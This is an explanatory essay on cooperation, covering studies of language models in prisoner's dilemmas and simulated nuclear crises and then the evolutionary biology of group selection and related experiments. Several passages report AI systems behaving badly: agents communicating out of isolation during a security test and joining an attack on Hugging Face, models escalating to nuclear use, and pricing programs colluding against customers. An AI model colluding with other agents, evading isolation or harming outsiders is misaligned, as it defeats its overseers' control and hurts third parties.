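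Over ten rounds against a tit-for-tat partner, a player who always defects earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 points. One who always cooperates earns 30, and one who cooperates for nine rounds and then defects earns 32. If partners reciprocate, GPT-5 Nano's strategy is therefore poor even for a selfish player, while Gemini 3 Pro's is close to ideal. Opus 4.6 gives up points by cooperating in the last round, but Affonso can't tell whether it does so because it values cooperation or because it doesn't apply backward induction.

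*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) later found similar differences. Claude 4.6 kept cooperating with generous partners through the final round, while GPT-5.2 reliably defected and Gemini 3's choice depended on the circumstances. A partner that knows which model it faces could use this to time its own defection.

A model that cooperates often may still be worse than people at predicting when a partner will cooperate in return. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people cooperated 56% of the time when they kept the same partner but only 29% when partners changed. A Qwen model always cooperated in both conditions, and a Phi model cooperated more with changing partners (50%) than with a fixed one (28%).

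### Is it the developer, the training or the ability?

Affonso found that a model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size, reasoning ability or generation. Cooperation fell across OpenAI's Mini models, from 50% in GPT-4o Mini to 39% in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6% in GPT-5 Mini. It rose across Google's Flash models, from 8% in Gemini 2.0 to 29% in 2.5 and 57% in Gemini 3. Both companies' models were becoming more capable, so greater capability alone can't explain both trends.

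Within some families, larger models seem to cooperate more. Anthropic's small Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time, and its larger models about 70%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time, far more than the small GPT-5 models. Affonso suggests that larger models may better represent the cooperative norms in the text they learn from.

However, the larger and smaller models didn't face the same opponents. Sixteen mostly small models played each other as well as fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. Nine larger ones played only fixed strategies, with a single trial of each pairing. A model that reciprocates will cooperate less if it often meets GPT-5 Nano, which cooperated 1.5% of the time, so part of the gap between Haiku and Opus may come from their opponents. The differences between developers are more secure, because Gemini 3 Flash was in the same group as GPT-5 Nano and cooperated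 57% of the time. The trials the report lists for the two groups add up to about 58,000, but it gives a total of 51,906 and doesn't explain the difference.

The developer's name is a proxy for a mixture of data, training methods and choices about how a model should behave, most of which companies don't publish. Liu and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of training, because they changed it while keeping the model the same. They gave Mistral 7B extra training on examples of forward-looking reasoning from a public goods game. With 80 rounds of memory, its cooperation in that game rose from 50% to almost 100%. It also rose from 17% to 96% and from 35% to 100% in two games the examples didn't cover, while the model's general abilities stayed about the same.

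This is good evidence that training can change cooperation without much change in ability, but it doesn't show that Mistral became a wiser partner. The model may partly have learned simply to cooperate, since 98% of the examples that passed the researchers' filter ended in cooperation. It also played only with copies of itself, and a model that always cooperates looks perfect when its partners do the same. Playing with a partner willing to exploit it would be a harder test.

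How much a model cooperates also depends on the set-up. Llama 3.3 70B contributed more than any other model in the public goods study and cooperated almost perfectly in several of Liu and colleagues' games, in both cases with copies of itself. In Affonso's games, it cooperated only 14% of the time after a partner had cooperated and 22% after a partner had defected. Affonso describes such patterns as "strategic personalities", but they change so much with the partners and instructions that they are a weak basis for predicting what a model will do elsewhere.

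The studies also measure different things. CooperBench mainly tests skill at working together, while Yadav and colleagues' experiment shows that an agent can have the skill and still not help. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent could score low on cooperation because it is selfish, doesn't see that reciprocity would benefit it, or expects its partner to defect. Averaging such results into one measure of "cooperation" would hide whether an agent was unwilling to cooperate or didn't know how.

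### Simulated crises

Games with small payoffs may be weak evidence of whether AI systems would settle a serious conflict. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models control eight invented countries in simulated crises. All five models tended to escalate, often through arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

More capable models haven't clearly cooperated more. In early 2026, Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers against one another. The models reasoned in detail about deception and each other's credibility, but at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95% of the 21 games. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose to give in.

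These results count against the idea that models which can reason about an opponent will therefore make peace. They are much weaker evidence about what the same models would do with real weapons, because the models may have treated the crisis as a game to win, and much of the fiction and strategic writing they learned from is about crises that escalate.

### Training in a world that doesn't respond

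Developers typically train a language model on existing text, adjust it with a fixed measure of what people prefer, and test it on fixed sets of questions. None of these changes in response to the model. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that this leaves out what cooperation requires, because people, institutions and other AI systems adapt to an AI system after its developer releases it. The more aggressively the system exploits a pattern in its training data, the more reason others have to change the pattern.

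One of their examples is AI assistants that book restaurant tables. Suppose there are 60 diners and 60 tables. An assistant learns from past data that it can improve its user's evening by booking three tables and choosing among them later. This works while only one assistant does it. If they all do, the first 20 assistants take all 60 tables, 40 diners get nothing, and 40 tables stand empty. Restaurants may then start to overbook. Each assistant has done what its developer trained it to do, but the result is bad for almost everyone.

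Trivedi and colleagues argue that a more capable assistant might still not foresee all this, because no past data can show how people will respond to a system that has never existed, people also respond to the predictions themselves, and there are too many possible combinations of responses to model. They add that even a system with perfect foresight shouldn't impose its solution, because people need to be able to contest decisions that affect them.

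The reply about prediction is too strong for this example. An assistant doesn't need to predict every diner's behaviour to realise that other assistants will copy a profitable trick. But realising this doesn't solve the problem, because the assistants are in a prisoner's dilemma. Training against partners that respond wouldn't necessarily solve it either, but a deposit on each booking would. Trivedi and colleagues recommend designing such institutions along with the AI systems, and that part of their proposal seems more important than the change in training.

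On the rival view, cooperation will improve with scale, as reasoning and coding have. The rise in cooperation in Google's models and the higher rates in Anthropic's larger ones fit this view. Conventional training has also produced models that reciprocate well, and Mistral learned to cooperate from extra training on a fixed set of examples, with no partner responding to it. These results count against a strong reading of the paper's title. However, the models' training data probably included a great deal about the prisoner's dilemma, and Trivedi and colleagues are mainly concerned with situations that nobody has written about yet. The fall in cooperation in OpenAI's small models and the behaviour of o3 are good evidence for the more modest claim that scale alone can't be relied on to produce cooperation.

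Another objection is that users will abandon uncooperative systems, so competition will eliminate them. Trivedi and colleagues answer that this works only if partners can recognise each other, reputations last, and bad behaviour has consequences before it does too much damage. A developer can retrain an AI system or release it under another name. They also cite experiments in which competing sellers' pricing programs learned to cooperate with each other at customers' expense, keeping prices above the competitive level without being told to.

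### Who is left out?

AI systems may cooperate more readily with systems like themselves. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested nine models, most of them recent, in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. All except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time in the ordinary version. The researchers then told each model how similar the other player was to it. Six models always defected at 0% similarity, cooperated more as similarity rose, and always cooperated at 100%.

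This can be a reasonable way to play. Suppose the other player will make the same choice as the model with probability *s*. With the usual payoffs, cooperating earns 3*s* on average and defecting earns 5(1 − *s*) + *s*, so cooperating is better when *s* is above 5/7, about 71%. The calculation treats the model's own choice as evidence of the other player's choice, which some decision theorists reject. The models' choices followed the researchers' formal account more closely when the models reasoned more, so reasoning may help AI systems cooperate with each other even where it makes them less generous to strangers.

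Whether cooperation between AI systems is good for people depends on what the systems cooperate to do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of OpenAI agents had communicated during a security test the month before, when they should have been working in isolation. According to METR, the agents also joined in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no part in the test.

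## Is cooperation a way of competing at a higher level?

The OpenAI agents that joined in the attack on Hugging Face cooperated with each other against an outsider. According to the competition claim, cooperation exists because it gives groups an advantage over outsiders. The idea goes back to Darwin, who also noticed its main difficulty, which is that the members who do the most for their group may have the fewest children.

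### From Darwin's tribes to Turchin's armies

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin imagined two tribes competing in the same country. He reasoned that the tribe with more brave, sympathetic and loyal members, who warned and defended each other, would defeat the other. A tribe with even more such members would later defeat the winner, so these qualities would slowly spread through the world.

This explains how the qualities spread from tribe to tribe, but not how they first became common within a tribe. Brave men die in battle more often than others, so Darwin doubted that natural selection could increase their number within a tribe. He suggested two other causes. People who think ahead learn that those who help others usually receive help in return. People also love praise and dread blame, so a man with no instinct for self-sacrifice might still risk his life for glory.

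In *The Biology of Moral Systems*, the biologist Richard Alexander (1987) argued that humans live in large groups because of the danger from other humans. He wrote that humans had become their own principal "hostile force of nature". Group life always has some disadvantages for the individual, and he concluded that no other threat was great enough to explain human societies. Animals that hunt together live in small groups, and those that band together against predators tend to do the same. Better weapons should also have allowed human hunters to manage with fewer companions. But when one human group grows, its neighbours must grow too or find allies, and this race has no natural end.

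Alexander argues by elimination, so his argument is only as strong as its list of alternatives. Large groups can also dig canals, trade, and store food against a bad harvest. Because his explanation fits a group of any size, it doesn't predict how large a particular group should be. Strate's 1982 comparison of cultures did give him some direct support, finding that defence against other groups explained differences in social organisation better than any alternative.

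Alexander thought that people usually help others and follow their group's rules because doing so benefits them or their relatives. In his account, someone who helps others gains a good reputation, and onlookers later help that person. Rules spread because onlookers punish a person who harms others, fearing that they might be next. Rivalry with other groups makes this system valuable, but members don't usually sacrifice their own interests for the group. Alexander thought biologists hardly ever needed selection between groups to explain animal behaviour, though he considered humans an excellent candidate for it.

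Turchin defines cooperation more strictly, as contributing to the common good at a personal loss. His example is volunteering for the army when an enemy attacks. One more soldier among millions won't change the outcome of the war, but that soldier may die, so a selfish person stays at home. If everyone reasons this way, the enemy overruns the country. Turchin concludes that societies whose members feel that serving is right will replace those whose members don't. He thinks genes mattered more than culture early in human evolution, and that culture matters much more now.

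This theory depends on how often whole groups disappear, not on how many people die. A group that loses a war on an open plain may not survive as a group, whereas in the mountains it can retreat and keep its way of life. Turchin therefore expects war to produce large, cooperative societies on plains but not in rugged country.

One reader of Turchin's essay objected that people would be unlikely to risk their lives beside companions they had never tested in something less dangerous, such as hunting. Turchin replied that he was mainly interested in how war eliminates less cooperative societies, rather than in how cooperation makes war possible. His answer is reasonable, but it means cooperation could have begun without war, which weakens the claim that rivalry between groups was necessary for it to evolve.

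### Losing ground in every group and gaining overall

A numerical example shows how Darwin's problem can be solved. Suppose two groups have ten members each, with eight cooperators in group A and two in group B. Each member has 2 offspring plus 5 times the share of cooperators in its group, but cooperators have 1 fewer because helping takes time and food. Offspring behave like their parents.

The members of a group face a social dilemma. A member that switches from defecting to cooperating gives up 1 offspring and gives everyone in the group, including itself, 0.5 more. It ends up 0.5 offspring worse off, but the group as a whole gains 4.

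| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 8 of 10 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Offspring of each cooperator | 5 | 2 | |
| Offspring of each defector | 6 | 3 | |
| Cooperators in the next generation | 40 of 52 (77%) | 4 of 28 (14%) | 44 of 80 (55%) |

The share of cooperators falls within each group but rises overall from 50% to 55%, because group A, where most members cooperate, produces 52 of the 80 offspring.

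In the early 1970s, George Price published an equation that separates the two effects. For groups that start at the same size, it says:

change in the overall share = Cov(*w*, *p*) / *w̄* + E(*w* × Δ*p*) / *w̄*

Here *p* is the share of cooperators in a group, Δ*p* is the change in that share, *w* is the group's average number of offspring per member, and *w̄* is the average of *w* over all groups. Cov is covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together, and E is the average over groups.

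The covariance term measures how much faster the more cooperative groups grow. Group A averages 5.2 offspring per member and group B averages 2.8, so *w̄* is 4. Group A's share of cooperators is 0.3 above average and its offspring per member are 1.2 above average, while group B is equally far below on both. The covariance is therefore 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.36, which divided by 4 gives a gain of 9 percentage points. The other term measures what cooperators lose within their groups. It is −0.16 / 4, a loss of 4 points, so the net gain is 5 points.

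Now suppose each group lives on an island with room for only ten. Group A still produces more offspring, but the extra ones have nowhere to live. The covariance term drops to zero, and the overall share is the average of 77% and 14%, or about 46%. The behaviour now declines, although it spread when groups could grow.

Even with room to grow, the gain doesn't last if the groups never mix. The overall share of cooperators peaks at about 62% after three generations and then falls. By then, nearly 90% of the population belongs to group A, and defectors are spreading there. Cooperation can survive only if something keeps renewing the differences between groups, such as large groups splitting into smaller ones that differ by chance, or cooperators seeking each other out.

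Biologists call this competition between groups, although groups A and B never fight and may never meet. Group A only contributes more members to the next generation. The arithmetic shows that unequal growth, whether or not war causes it, can spread a behaviour that is at a disadvantage within every group, which answers Darwin's question.

### Whom does each individual compete against?

The islands show that cooperation depends on whether individuals compete mainly with their own group or with the whole population. Biologists call this the scale of competition. In *Evolutionary Foundations of Cooperation and Group Cohesion* (2009), the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank worked out its effect in a model of a shared resource, such as a pasture.

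Each member of the group has a level of selfishness between 0 and 1. Its share of the pasture depends on its selfishness divided by the group's average, and the pasture's value is 1 minus that average. If the average is 0.5, the pasture is worth 0.5, and a member at 0.6 takes 1.2 times an equal share. That member gets 0.6, while an average member gets 0.5. If everyone moves to 0.6, each gets only 0.4.

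Two other quantities matter. Relatedness, *r*, measures how alike the members of a group are, from 0 if they are no more alike than strangers to 1 if they are identical. Shared genes are the usual reason for the likeness, but the model works with any cause. The share of competition that is local, *s*, is the probability that an individual's success depends only on how it does compared with its own group. Frank finds that selfishness settles at:

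*z* = (1 − *r*) / (1 − *rs*)

At this level, nobody does better by being slightly more or less selfish. A little more selfishness brings a proportional gain of (1 − *r*) / *z* from a larger share of the pasture. The gain shrinks as *r* rises, because a selfish member tends to have selfish companions. The proportional loss from a less productive pasture is *r*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *z*). This loss shrinks as *s* rises, because a poorer pasture puts a member at a disadvantage only against outsiders. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives the formula.

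| Share of competition that is local (*s*) | Selfishness when *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 / 1 = 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.75 = 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 |

When all competition is local, selfishness reaches its maximum at any relatedness (*r*) below 1, because an individual's companions are also its only competitors. For example, two brothers whose success depends only on outdoing each other gain nothing by making the family richer.

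In *Does Capitalism Kill Cooperation?*, Turchin applies his theory to competition within and between companies. In Frank's terms, a firm that gives a bonus to its best salesperson raises *s*, while one that pays everyone a bonus when the firm outsells a rival lowers it. Turchin's evidence about firms is thin. It comes mainly from a book on Silicon Valley by two men who spent decades bringing investors and entrepreneurs together, and he accepts that it isn't a rigorous study.

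Groups also tend to compete less often than individuals. Neighbours may compete every day, while their groups clash once in a generation. Frank (2024), in *Natural selection at multiple scales*, accounts for this by letting groups compete *f* times as often as individuals (the paper uses a different letter). Selfishness then settles at (1 − *r*) / (1 − *r* + *rf*). With *r* at 0.5, selfishness is 0.5 if groups compete as often as individuals, but 0.91 if they compete a tenth as often. Rare contests can still have a large effect if groups differ greatly from each other. With *r* at 0.9, selfishness falls to 0.53 even when groups compete a tenth as often.

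The effect of competition also depends on whose resources individuals are competing for. In another of Frank's models, each individual takes resources from the population at large instead of from its own group. With *r* at 0.5, selfishness rises from 0.5 to 0.67, because the individual is no longer taking from companions who resemble it. Competition with outsiders favours restraint when a productive group gives its members an advantage, but it can favour greed when individuals take the outsiders' resources.

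### From genes to colonies

The conflict between individual and group also occurs inside cells and bodies. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry argued in 1995 that life became more complex through a series of major transitions, in which things that had reproduced separately became parts of something larger. Genes came together in cells, cells in bodies, and insects in colonies. After each transition, the new units could compete with each other much as the two groups of ten did, but parts of each unit could also gain at the expense of the whole.

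| Unit | Parts | How a part can gain at the expense of the whole | What limits this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell | Genes | By copying itself more often than the others | Chromosomes, which copy many genes together |
| Body | Cells | By dividing without restraint, as in cancer | Growth from a single cell, so that nearly all cells share the same genes |
| Insect colony | Insects | By becoming a queen instead of a worker | Older colony members, who control how the young develop |

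Competition between units favours those whose parts work together, but it acts too slowly to stop every part that gains at the others' expense. A cancer can spread through a body in a few years, long before selection between bodies has any effect. Each transition therefore depended on something that suppressed competition among the parts of the new unit. If no part can get ahead of the others, a part can do better only by making the whole do better.

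Sexual reproduction is an example. An animal has two copies of most genes and passes only one of each pair to each offspring. Meiosis, the process that makes eggs and sperm, normally gives each copy an even chance of being passed on. Suppose a gene gets into 90% of an animal's sperm instead of 50%, so that it reaches 1.8 times as many offspring. While it is rare, it can spread even if it reduces the number of offspring by 40%, because 1.8 × 0.6 = 1.08, which is more than 1. Such genes exist but are exceptions. Because meiosis is usually fair, a gene can normally spread only by helping the animal as a whole, so biologists can treat the animal as a single individual.

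Unrelated members can also cooperate if someone polices them. Frank added policing to the pasture model by letting members give up some of their own resources to suppress competition. If policing suppresses a fraction *a* of the competition, the group behaves as though its relatedness were *a* + (1 − *a*)*r*. For example, a group with *r* = 0.2 that suppresses three quarters of its competition behaves like a group with *r* = 0.8 without policing. Groups with low relatedness gain the most from policing, since close relatives already restrain themselves.

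In the model, policing makes the members more competitive by nature, because competitive urges do little harm while the group suppresses them. Frank compares a group that relies on policing to a deep-sea fish, whose high internal pressure is harmless at depth but makes it explode at the surface. The group may fall apart if the policing stops.

Flack and colleagues saw a mild version of this in a captive colony of pigtailed macaques, where dominant males break up fights. When the researchers moved these males behind a wall, the remaining monkeys fought more and played and groomed each other less. This is good evidence that policing reduces fighting within a group, but the experiment didn't test whether rivalry with other groups had produced the policing.

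Those who suppress rivalry may do so for their own benefit. Some ants grow fungus for food and prevent different strains from mixing in their gardens. Mixed strains would compete with each other and yield less, so keeping them apart makes the fungus more cooperative and gives the ants more food.

### Is this selection between groups, or help for relatives?

Many biologists would describe all this without mentioning competition between groups. They use the biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule, which says that a helpful behaviour spreads if *r* × *b* is greater than *c*, where *b* is the benefit to the recipients, *c* is what the helper gives up, and *r* is how closely the helper and recipients are related. Helping can spread because relatives are likely to carry the same genes as the helper. Biologists call this kin selection.

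The rule gives the correct answer for the two groups of ten. Relatedness, *r*, is here the fraction of the total variance that lies between groups. The shares of 80% and 20% each differ from the average by 0.3, so the variance between groups is 0.3² = 0.09. The total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so *r* is 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36. With *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, *rb* is 1.8, which is greater than *c*, so cooperation spreads.

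Whether cooperation spreads depends heavily on who is grouped together. In this example, it spreads only if *r* is above 0.2. If groups of ten form at random, *r* is about 0.1, because each member resembles itself perfectly and the other nine not at all, so cooperation declines. If each group consists of ten siblings, *r* is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, and cooperation spreads easily.

Frank concludes that in models of this kind, kin selection and group selection are two descriptions of the same process. Others dispute whether this is always so. Böttcher and Nagler (2016) observe in *Promotion of Cooperation by Selective Group Extinction* that the answer depends on a model's assumptions and even on how researchers write down the mathematics.

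If the same numbers fit both kin selection and group selection, a biologist can't use that fit to show that rivalry between groups caused cooperation. The evidence has to include groups that grew, shrank or disappeared because of how well their members cooperated. However, kin selection in its ordinary sense can't easily explain a modern army, because most of the soldiers are strangers. To apply Hamilton's rule there, *r* would have to measure similarity in customs or loyalties instead of family ties.

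### Migration, and the reply from culture

Selection between groups depends on differences between them, and migration makes groups more alike. Suppose one cooperator from group A swaps places with one defector from group B before anyone reproduces. Group A now has seven cooperators and group B has three. Group A still grows faster, but *r* has fallen from 0.36 to 0.16, below the 0.2 needed for cooperators to gain share overall. Their overall share falls from 50% to 48.75%, whereas without the exchange it would have risen to 55%.

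Böttcher and Nagler studied migration in a model where individuals reproduce, full groups occasionally split in two, and another group dies out each time one splits. With ten groups of up to ten members, no migration, and groups dying out at random, cooperation has the advantage only if the benefit of helping is at least 2.25 times what the helper gives up. If less cooperative groups are more likely to die out, the required ratio falls to about 1.6. This supports Turchin's emphasis on whole groups dying out.

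A little migration can cancel that advantage. Suppose a full group splits one time in a thousand and otherwise loses a member. If just one offspring in 200 moves to another group, the necessary ratio rises from 1.6 to about 4.6, according to Böttcher and Nagler's formula. Human groups have usually exchanged far more people than this through marriage, capture and trade, so selection between groups looks like a weak explanation for any inherited human tendency to sacrifice oneself for strangers.

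Turchin and others who study cultural evolution have a good reply, which is that people can change their behaviour when they move. If the cooperator who joins group B starts to defect like its new neighbours, and the defector who joins group A starts to cooperate, the groups' shares of cooperators stay at 80% and 20%. Language, religion and the wish to fit in can all keep neighbouring groups' customs distinct in this way, even as people move between them.

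Punishment can make the difference between groups more stable. In the example, a defector gains 0.5 offspring. If members of a cooperative group impose a penalty greater than 0.5 on defectors, each member does better by cooperating. In a group where nearly everyone defects, nobody imposes the penalty, so defecting is still better. Both customs are then stable, as hunting stags and hunting hares are in the stag hunt.

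*Steady-State and Dynamical Behavior of a PDE Model of Multilevel Selection* (Alexiou and Cooney, 2024) models groups with such customs competing in pairs, where the winner replaces the loser with a copy of itself. In the model, any amount of this competition eventually leads to cooperation everywhere, because individual interest no longer undermines cooperation within groups. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson reached a similar result earlier. Real conquerors rarely turn a defeated people into a copy of themselves, so the process would be slower and less complete outside the model.

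The cultural argument shows how selection between groups can work, but it also changes the claim that cooperation is a way of competing. Because the group penalizes people who don't cooperate, cooperating benefits each member and is no longer a sacrifice. This is closer to Alexander's view of morality than to Turchin's volunteer. Competition between groups also no longer has to create cooperation, only to determine which of several stable customs spreads. Harmful customs that happen to accompany a winning one can spread with it.

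Cultures can also compete without fighting. *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups* (Cooney, Levin and colleagues, 2022) uses the same equations for a group that copies a more successful group's behaviour as for a group that dies out and is replaced. The two cases are very different for the people involved, who might adopt a neighbour's laws in the first and be conquered in the second.

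### How good is the result?

Cooney and colleagues show that groups needn't end up behaving in the way that is best for them, however strong the competition between them becomes. They consider many groups in which defectors always do better than the cooperators around them, but a group of cooperators does better than a group of defectors. Cooperation survives only if competition between groups is strong enough compared with competition inside them. Competition between groups must be stronger if a lone defector in a cooperative group gains more or if few groups start close to full cooperation, and it can be weaker if cooperation benefits the group more.

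Suppose the members of each group play prisoner's dilemmas with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, so a group of defectors averages 1 and a group of cooperators averages 3. If competition between groups is at or below the strength needed to sustain cooperation, every group ends up with only defectors. At twice that strength, the average payoff across all groups settles at 2, and at four times it settles at 2.5. The average approaches 3 only as competition between groups becomes overwhelmingly strong.

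The result is worse when a group does best with a mixture of cooperators and defectors. Imagine a village where cooperating means standing guard, and if everybody stands guard, nobody farms. The average payoff is 0 if nobody guards, 0.67 if two thirds do, and 0.5 if everybody does. The long-run average can't rise above 0.5, however strong the competition between villages. Defectors gain ground in every mixed village, so a village with the ideal mixture doesn't keep it, while a village of pure cooperators has no defectors to spread. Cooney and colleagues call this the shadow of lower-level selection. Alexiou and Cooney found the same limit in simulations where groups compete directly in pairs, but they haven't proved that it always holds there.

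The villagers could solve this problem with a rota, with everyone standing guard two days out of three. To do this, they must see that a mixture is best, agree on it and notice who misses a turn. People who can plan and keep agreements may therefore do better than competition alone would, though competition between groups can produce a good deal of cooperation even among creatures that understand nothing.

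### Cooperation with no rival group

A more direct objection to the strict version of the competition claim is that patient players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can cooperate because each wants to keep the other's help, even if there is no other pair to compete with. Darwin used the same motive to try to explain how helpfulness began inside a tribe.

In a simpler model of mutual benefit, also by Frank, individuals of two kinds have resources that are worth more together. Each can keep its own resource, worth 1, or offer it to a partner. If both offer, each gets 4. An individual that offers alone gets 0. Offering is better when the partner is more than 25% likely to offer too. When nobody offers yet, the behaviour can spread only if *r* is above 0.25, where *r* now measures how strongly those who offer tend to meet others who offer. Once everybody offers, *r* no longer needs to be that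 high, because anyone who stops would drop from 4 to 1.

Frank's example is animals and the bacteria in their bodies. The bacteria make nutrients that the animal needs, and some of these bacteria can't live anywhere else. Neither side needs a rival group to keep the arrangement going, although each may still try to get more out of it.

These cases are compatible with a weaker claim about competition, because reciprocity and group rivalry often work together. Cooney and colleagues found that when group members reciprocate or tend to meet others like themselves, competition between groups usually supports more cooperation than the separate effects would suggest. Reciprocity reduces what a defector can gain, so a smaller advantage for the group can outweigh that gain.

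The strict claim can be true only if "competition" is defined very broadly. Alexander argued that cooperation can't last unless it helps the cooperators have more surviving offspring than members of other groups do, and he counted this as at least indirect competition between groups. By that standard, two families who share food during a famine are competing with every family that doesn't. This definition makes the claim almost impossible to refute, but the claim no longer implies that people need an enemy to cooperate.

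## Does competition between groups produce cooperation within them?

In theory, competition between groups can spread cooperation even when cooperators do worse than the defectors around them. Showing that this has happened is harder, because rivalry and cooperation could be correlated for several reasons. Rivalry might make people cooperate more. It might eliminate the least cooperative groups without changing anyone's behaviour. Or it might not increase cooperation at all, and the two might occur together because, for example, only people who already cooperate can raise an army.

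Experimenters can tell these explanations apart, but only in small, artificial contests. The explanations are harder to separate in historical conflicts between whole societies, because societies were not assigned to war or peace at random.

### Bacteria that share iron

The cleanest test uses the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, which infects the lungs of people with cystic fibrosis. It needs iron, but most iron is in a form it can't absorb, so it releases molecules called siderophores that capture the iron. Any bacterium nearby can then take up that iron, including mutants that save energy by not making siderophores.

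In 2004, the biologists Ashleigh Griffin, Stuart West and Angus Buckling reported an experiment that began with equal numbers of siderophore makers and mutants. Each of their 16 populations lived in 12 tubes. They varied relatedness by starting each tube with one strain or two, and they separately varied the scale of competition. In some populations they mixed the contents of all 12 tubes before picking the founders of the next generation, so tubes with more growth supplied more founders. In the others they took the same number of founders from every tube, regardless of growth.

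Siderophore makers did better when the bacteria in a tube were closely related and when the tubes competed with each other. Relatedness mattered less when competition was local. Together these three effects explained 94% of the variation in the makers' share, and Frank's model of a shared pasture predicts all three.

However, the makers increased in only one of the four arrangements, in which each tube started with a single strain and the tubes competed. When every tube started with a mixture, competition between tubes wasn't enough, because the tubes differed too little for a productive one to spread the makers. So competition between groups can select for cooperation, but it doesn't always.

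Bacteria in one tube did not attack those in another, and the losing tubes were simply less productive. This kind of cooperation may instead harm the patient, since siderophores seem to help the bacteria cause disease. Griffin and her colleagues suggested that a disease-control programme might favour milder strains by making the bacteria compete more locally.

### People playing for prizes

In 2006, West and others used a prisoner's dilemma with cash prizes to test how the scale of competition affects cooperation in people. Players cooperated less when they competed for the prizes mainly against the people they were playing with.

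The usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 show why. If two people play each other and the higher scorer wins a prize, scoring 3 points each is no better than scoring 1 each, because both are ties. If the prize goes to the best score among 100 people, a pair with 3 points each is ahead of every pair with 1 point each. Competition with outsiders therefore makes cooperation worthwhile, even though nobody here belongs to a team. *Local competition promotes hurtful behaviour* describes a later experiment in which strangers could help or hurt one another, and local competition made them more hurtful.

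*Between-group competition and human cooperation* (Puurtinen and Mappes, 2008) reports an experiment in which 192 students at a Finnish university played a public goods game in groups of four, with and without a rival group. In each round, every player received 20 units of money and chose how many to put into a common pot, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. In the version with rivals, two groups then compared their total earnings. The richer group received twice the difference, and the poorer group lost the same amount. Everyone played ten rounds of each version with new, anonymous partners every time, so nobody could build a reputation or retaliate.

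| | No rival group | Rival group |
|---|---|---|
| What one more unit contributed does for the contributor | −0.5 | 0 |
| What it does for each of the other three members | +0.5 | +1 |
| What it does for each of the four rivals | – | −0.5 |
| Average earnings over ten rounds | 251 | 333 |
| Average contribution per round implied by those earnings | 5.1 | 13.3 |

When groups faced a rival, contributions more than doubled and stayed nearly constant over the ten rounds, instead of falling as they did without one. Players also saw members of their own group more as collaborators. They reported more anger at those who gave less, by 14.2 points on a 100-point scale, and slightly more guilt when they earned more than the others.

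This result is hard to interpret because, as the first row of the table shows, rivalry removed the contributor's loss entirely, so the game was no longer a social dilemma for the individual. People who can help three others at no loss to themselves may do so even if they don't care about beating anyone. Puurtinen and Mappes think competition between groups works this way, by bringing the individual's interest closer to the group's. That is fair, but an experimenter could do the same without rivalry by raising the return on contributions.

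The contest was also unusually mild, because it moved money between groups without destroying any. Players earned about 8 units more per round when their group had a rival. A contest that destroyed more than that per player each round would have left everyone poorer despite the extra cooperation, as many wars do.

### Does it take a rival?

Many experiments award a prize to the winning group, which gives members a reason to contribute apart from the rivalry itself. Suppose each member of a group gets a bonus of 30 if the group raises 60, and the others have already given 45. The last member gains by giving the remaining 15, whether 60 is a target set by the experimenter or the amount needed to beat a rival group. *No unique effect of intergroup competition on cooperation* makes this objection to earlier studies and reports that fixed targets raised cooperation as much as competition did.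 The objection applies less to Puurtinen and Mappes, whose payments depended on the size of the gap between groups, so no single contribution brought a large bonus.

If rivalry between groups raised cooperation only through incentives, it should have no effect when nothing depends on winning. The evidence is mixed. Böhm and Rockenbach (2013), in *The Inter-Group Comparison*, found that groups cooperated more when they could compare themselves with another group, because members didn't want to fall behind. Burton-Chellew and West (2012), in *Pseudocompetition among groups increases human cooperation in a public-goods game*, also found that the mere appearance of competition increased cooperation. But in another public goods experiment, comparison alone did not raise contributions, which became very high only when the lowest-earning groups had to stop playing. Removing the lowest-earning individuals,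 regardless of group, had no such effect.

Competition between groups can also make people take less from a shared resource. In *Between-group competition enhances cooperation in public goods appropriation games*, 276 students played in groups of four. A group did better if its members left more of their shared resource alone, and they left more when groups competed. So the effect isn't limited to games in which people give money, though most players in this research have been students playing for small sums.

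### Trust among workers in competing firms

Competition between firms lets researchers study rivalry outside the laboratory and apart from war. The economists Patrick Francois, Thomas Fujiwara and Tanguy van Ypersele (2018) found that people working in more competitive industries trusted others more. Trust also rose among people who moved to more competitive industries, and in American states where bank deregulation had helped increase competition between firms. In a laboratory experiment, people became more trusting when their groups faced more competition.

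The results agree, but each has a different weakness. People who move to a competitive industry may be changing in other ways. Bank deregulation affects jobs and incomes as well as competition, and richer people tend to be more trusting. The laboratory experiment avoids both problems but is brief and artificial. Together, the results make it likely that competition between firms increases trust, but not that it does so by eliminating firms whose workers distrust each other. Workers might instead learn that a firm under pressure needs them to cooperate.

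### Communities after a war

A review by Michal Bauer, Christopher Blattman and others (2016) covered nearly 20 studies of people who had been exposed to war, with data from more than 40 countries. People who had suffered more violence generally participated more in their communities and behaved more cooperatively in experiments.

Perhaps these people were different to begin with, because armed groups may target community leaders or active families. Blattman's own research in northern Uganda is less open to this objection than most studies. Rebels there abducted young people largely without regard to who they were, and those who returned were 27% more likely to vote than similar people who had not been abducted. A prior interest in voting is unlikely to explain that difference.

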